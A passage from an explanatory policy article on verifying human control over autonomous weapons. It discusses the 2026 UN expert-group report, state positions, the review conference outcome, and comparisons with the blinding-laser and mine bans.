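Decision times and refusal rates are harder to fake if the auditor chooses what to compare. Someone who is really judging takes longer over a blurred picture than a clear one, and refuses wrong proposals more often than right ones. Operators who filled a quota of refusals at random would refuse both at the same rate. Airports test X-ray screeners by inserting false images of weapons among the real bags, and an army could run a similar test in an exercise by slipping in proposals that supervisors know to be wrong. If operators refused 45 of 50, they were checking the proposals. If they refused 2 of 50, the approvals in their combat records would be very weak evidence of judgment. An army is unlikely to plant errors during real attacks, and soldiers behave better in exercises, so the results would probably overstate how carefully operators check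 in combat.

Limits on area, duration and number of attacks restrict the harm a weapon can do even if its operator isn't paying attention. For example, a drone might have to attack within 50 metres of a point and within two minutes. Hoskins's criticism is a strong objection to rules that rely on approval alone, but a much weaker one to these limits.

### What the UN text contains

The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying, selecting and attacking a target with deadly effect without an operator intervening. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that "capable" makes the description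 very broad. In a network where one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third machine fires, even assets that are not weapons might count as parts of the system.

On the last day, according to a UN transcript, the chair put on record an interpretation that considers only what a system can do, not its intended purpose or main function. The chair read "specific group of targets" much as the US directive does, so a weapon that picks its own objects from a class still counts as autonomous. That includes a drone that a crew sends to find propane tanks, even if the crew chose the district.

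A sham approval may take a weapon outside the description. In July 2024 the draft also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) supported that wording because it closed a loophole. The draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), leaves it out, so a government could argue that any press of a button is a human intervention.

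The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists how states "should" ensure it:

- They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself.
- The system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without a person.
- Someone should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself.
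- The weapon should operate within a defined perimeter and attack only military objects.

These match the last row of the table above, but the draft gives no figures. Under the draft, states should prevent and reduce automation bias (deference to machines) "as much as possible". They should also provide understandable interfaces and training.

The draft does not require states to record attacks. It requires them to have effective "internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war, so the army that launched the weapon would investigate itself. No outside body would check anything. States may voluntarily share how they conduct legal reviews of new weapons.

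The closest thing to a duty to keep records was a requirement that a weapon's effects be traceable and explainable to the people responsible for its use. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected in January that this wording had been dropped from the draft. It was back by July, since the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes paragraph 39(c) of that month's draft, which covers traceability and explainability. Negotiators changed the text again in the final week. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to a transcript of preparations for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair's summary of the final report at the same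 meeting covers human control, risk reduction and accountability, but not attack records or outside checks.

The ICRC wants two additional rules that would make violations easier to see. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would allow the remaining autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. It wants the second rule because a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a civilian bus again by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would also help investigators, because a burnt-out tank is still recognisable a week later, while nobody can tell from a burnt-out bus who was using it. An examiner who can read a drone's software could also look for "person" in its list of labels, although a program may recognise people in order to avoid them.

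Türkiye, where the Kargu-2 is made, joined the consensus with reservations. According to the UN transcript, it said that control does not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data. Under that reading, inspectors could not demand the files that the Ukrainian specialists read in the Molniyas.

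### Two more years of talks

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a treaty mandate. JURIST reports that the conference gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to work out an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding until the drafting is complete.

The United States favours voluntary norms. Its directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which allows a low level for some weapons. Russia sees no convincing argument for any new restriction. It told the preparatory meeting in September that autonomous weapons could reduce war's harm to civilians, and that human control matters but each state should decide on its forms and methods. If each state chooses its own method of control, an auditor has no common standard to apply.

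China welcomed the September report and asked for a next mandate that everyone could accept. China's 2018 position paper supports limits only on weapons that have no human involvement in the whole process, can't be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects and can evolve by learning. Those limits would not cover a drone with a working off switch.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to one. In September Austria had warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not resolve anything. The mandate for 2027 and 2028 goes somewhat further, because the group is to draft an instrument. But the convention works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can still block a treaty.

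The United States and China, the two strongest military powers, may have reached an agreement outside Geneva. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi, who met in Shenzhen in November 2026, had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement. In China's account, the two countries agreed to keep AI under human control in general. By contrast, the White House put in writing in November 2024 that President Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An auditor can't measure compliance with a spoken promise that humans will be "involved", since even an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is involved.

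### Bans that have no inspectors

Governments that oppose a treaty, and some independent analysts, argue that an unverifiable rule is worse than none because countries that comply give up a useful weapon while those that cheat keep it without being exposed. The usual example is the Soviet Union, which in 1975 joined the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no inspectors, and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme that lasted until after the Cold War.

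Supporters of a treaty answer by pointing to bans that have held up reasonably well without inspectors. In October 1995 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. A Chinese company was already marketing such a weapon, and the Pentagon cancelled an American laser system the same month. Nobody checks factories or depots, yet no army is known to have used blinding lasers systematically since. A violation would be fairly easy to recognise, because many soldiers would arrive at field hospitals with the same retinal burns.

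The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 works in a similar way. Governments report on their own stockpiles each year, and campaign groups check what they can in an annual survey, the *Landmine Monitor*. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. Outsiders have also caught a member state, Ukraine, breaking the rules. In 2023 Human Rights Watch documented antipersonnel mines that Ukrainian rockets had scattered around Izium while Russia held the city, and Ukraine promised to look into it. The researchers didn't need access to a Ukrainian depot because the mines and rocket remains lay on the ground, and the direction of fire pointed to the side that had launched them.

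The ban on mines is under more strain than the ban on blinding lasers. Blinding lasers were never very useful, so armies lost little by giving them up. Mines are useful against an invading army, and Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all left the mine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They withdrew openly, which is better than cheating, but they did not keep the ban when they faced a serious threat on their borders. Autonomous targeting is more like mines than lasers because it lets a drone finish its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot, and both armies in Ukraine badly want that.

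The comparison is weakest on evidence. A blinded soldier or a mine in a field proves which weapon someone used, but the wounds a drone causes look the same in every mode, so a ban on one mode would get less help from doctors, journalists and campaigners.

A treaty could make wreckage more useful as evidence by banning attack drones that carry target-recognition code but have no means of receiving a command. Any intact dud would then be evidence of a violation, much as a mine is, whether or not its software had ever chosen a target. An examiner would still have to read the code, and armies could respond by fitting a cheap receiver that nobody uses. But a receiver would at least let someone call off an attack, and an investigator could ask who was supposed to give that order.
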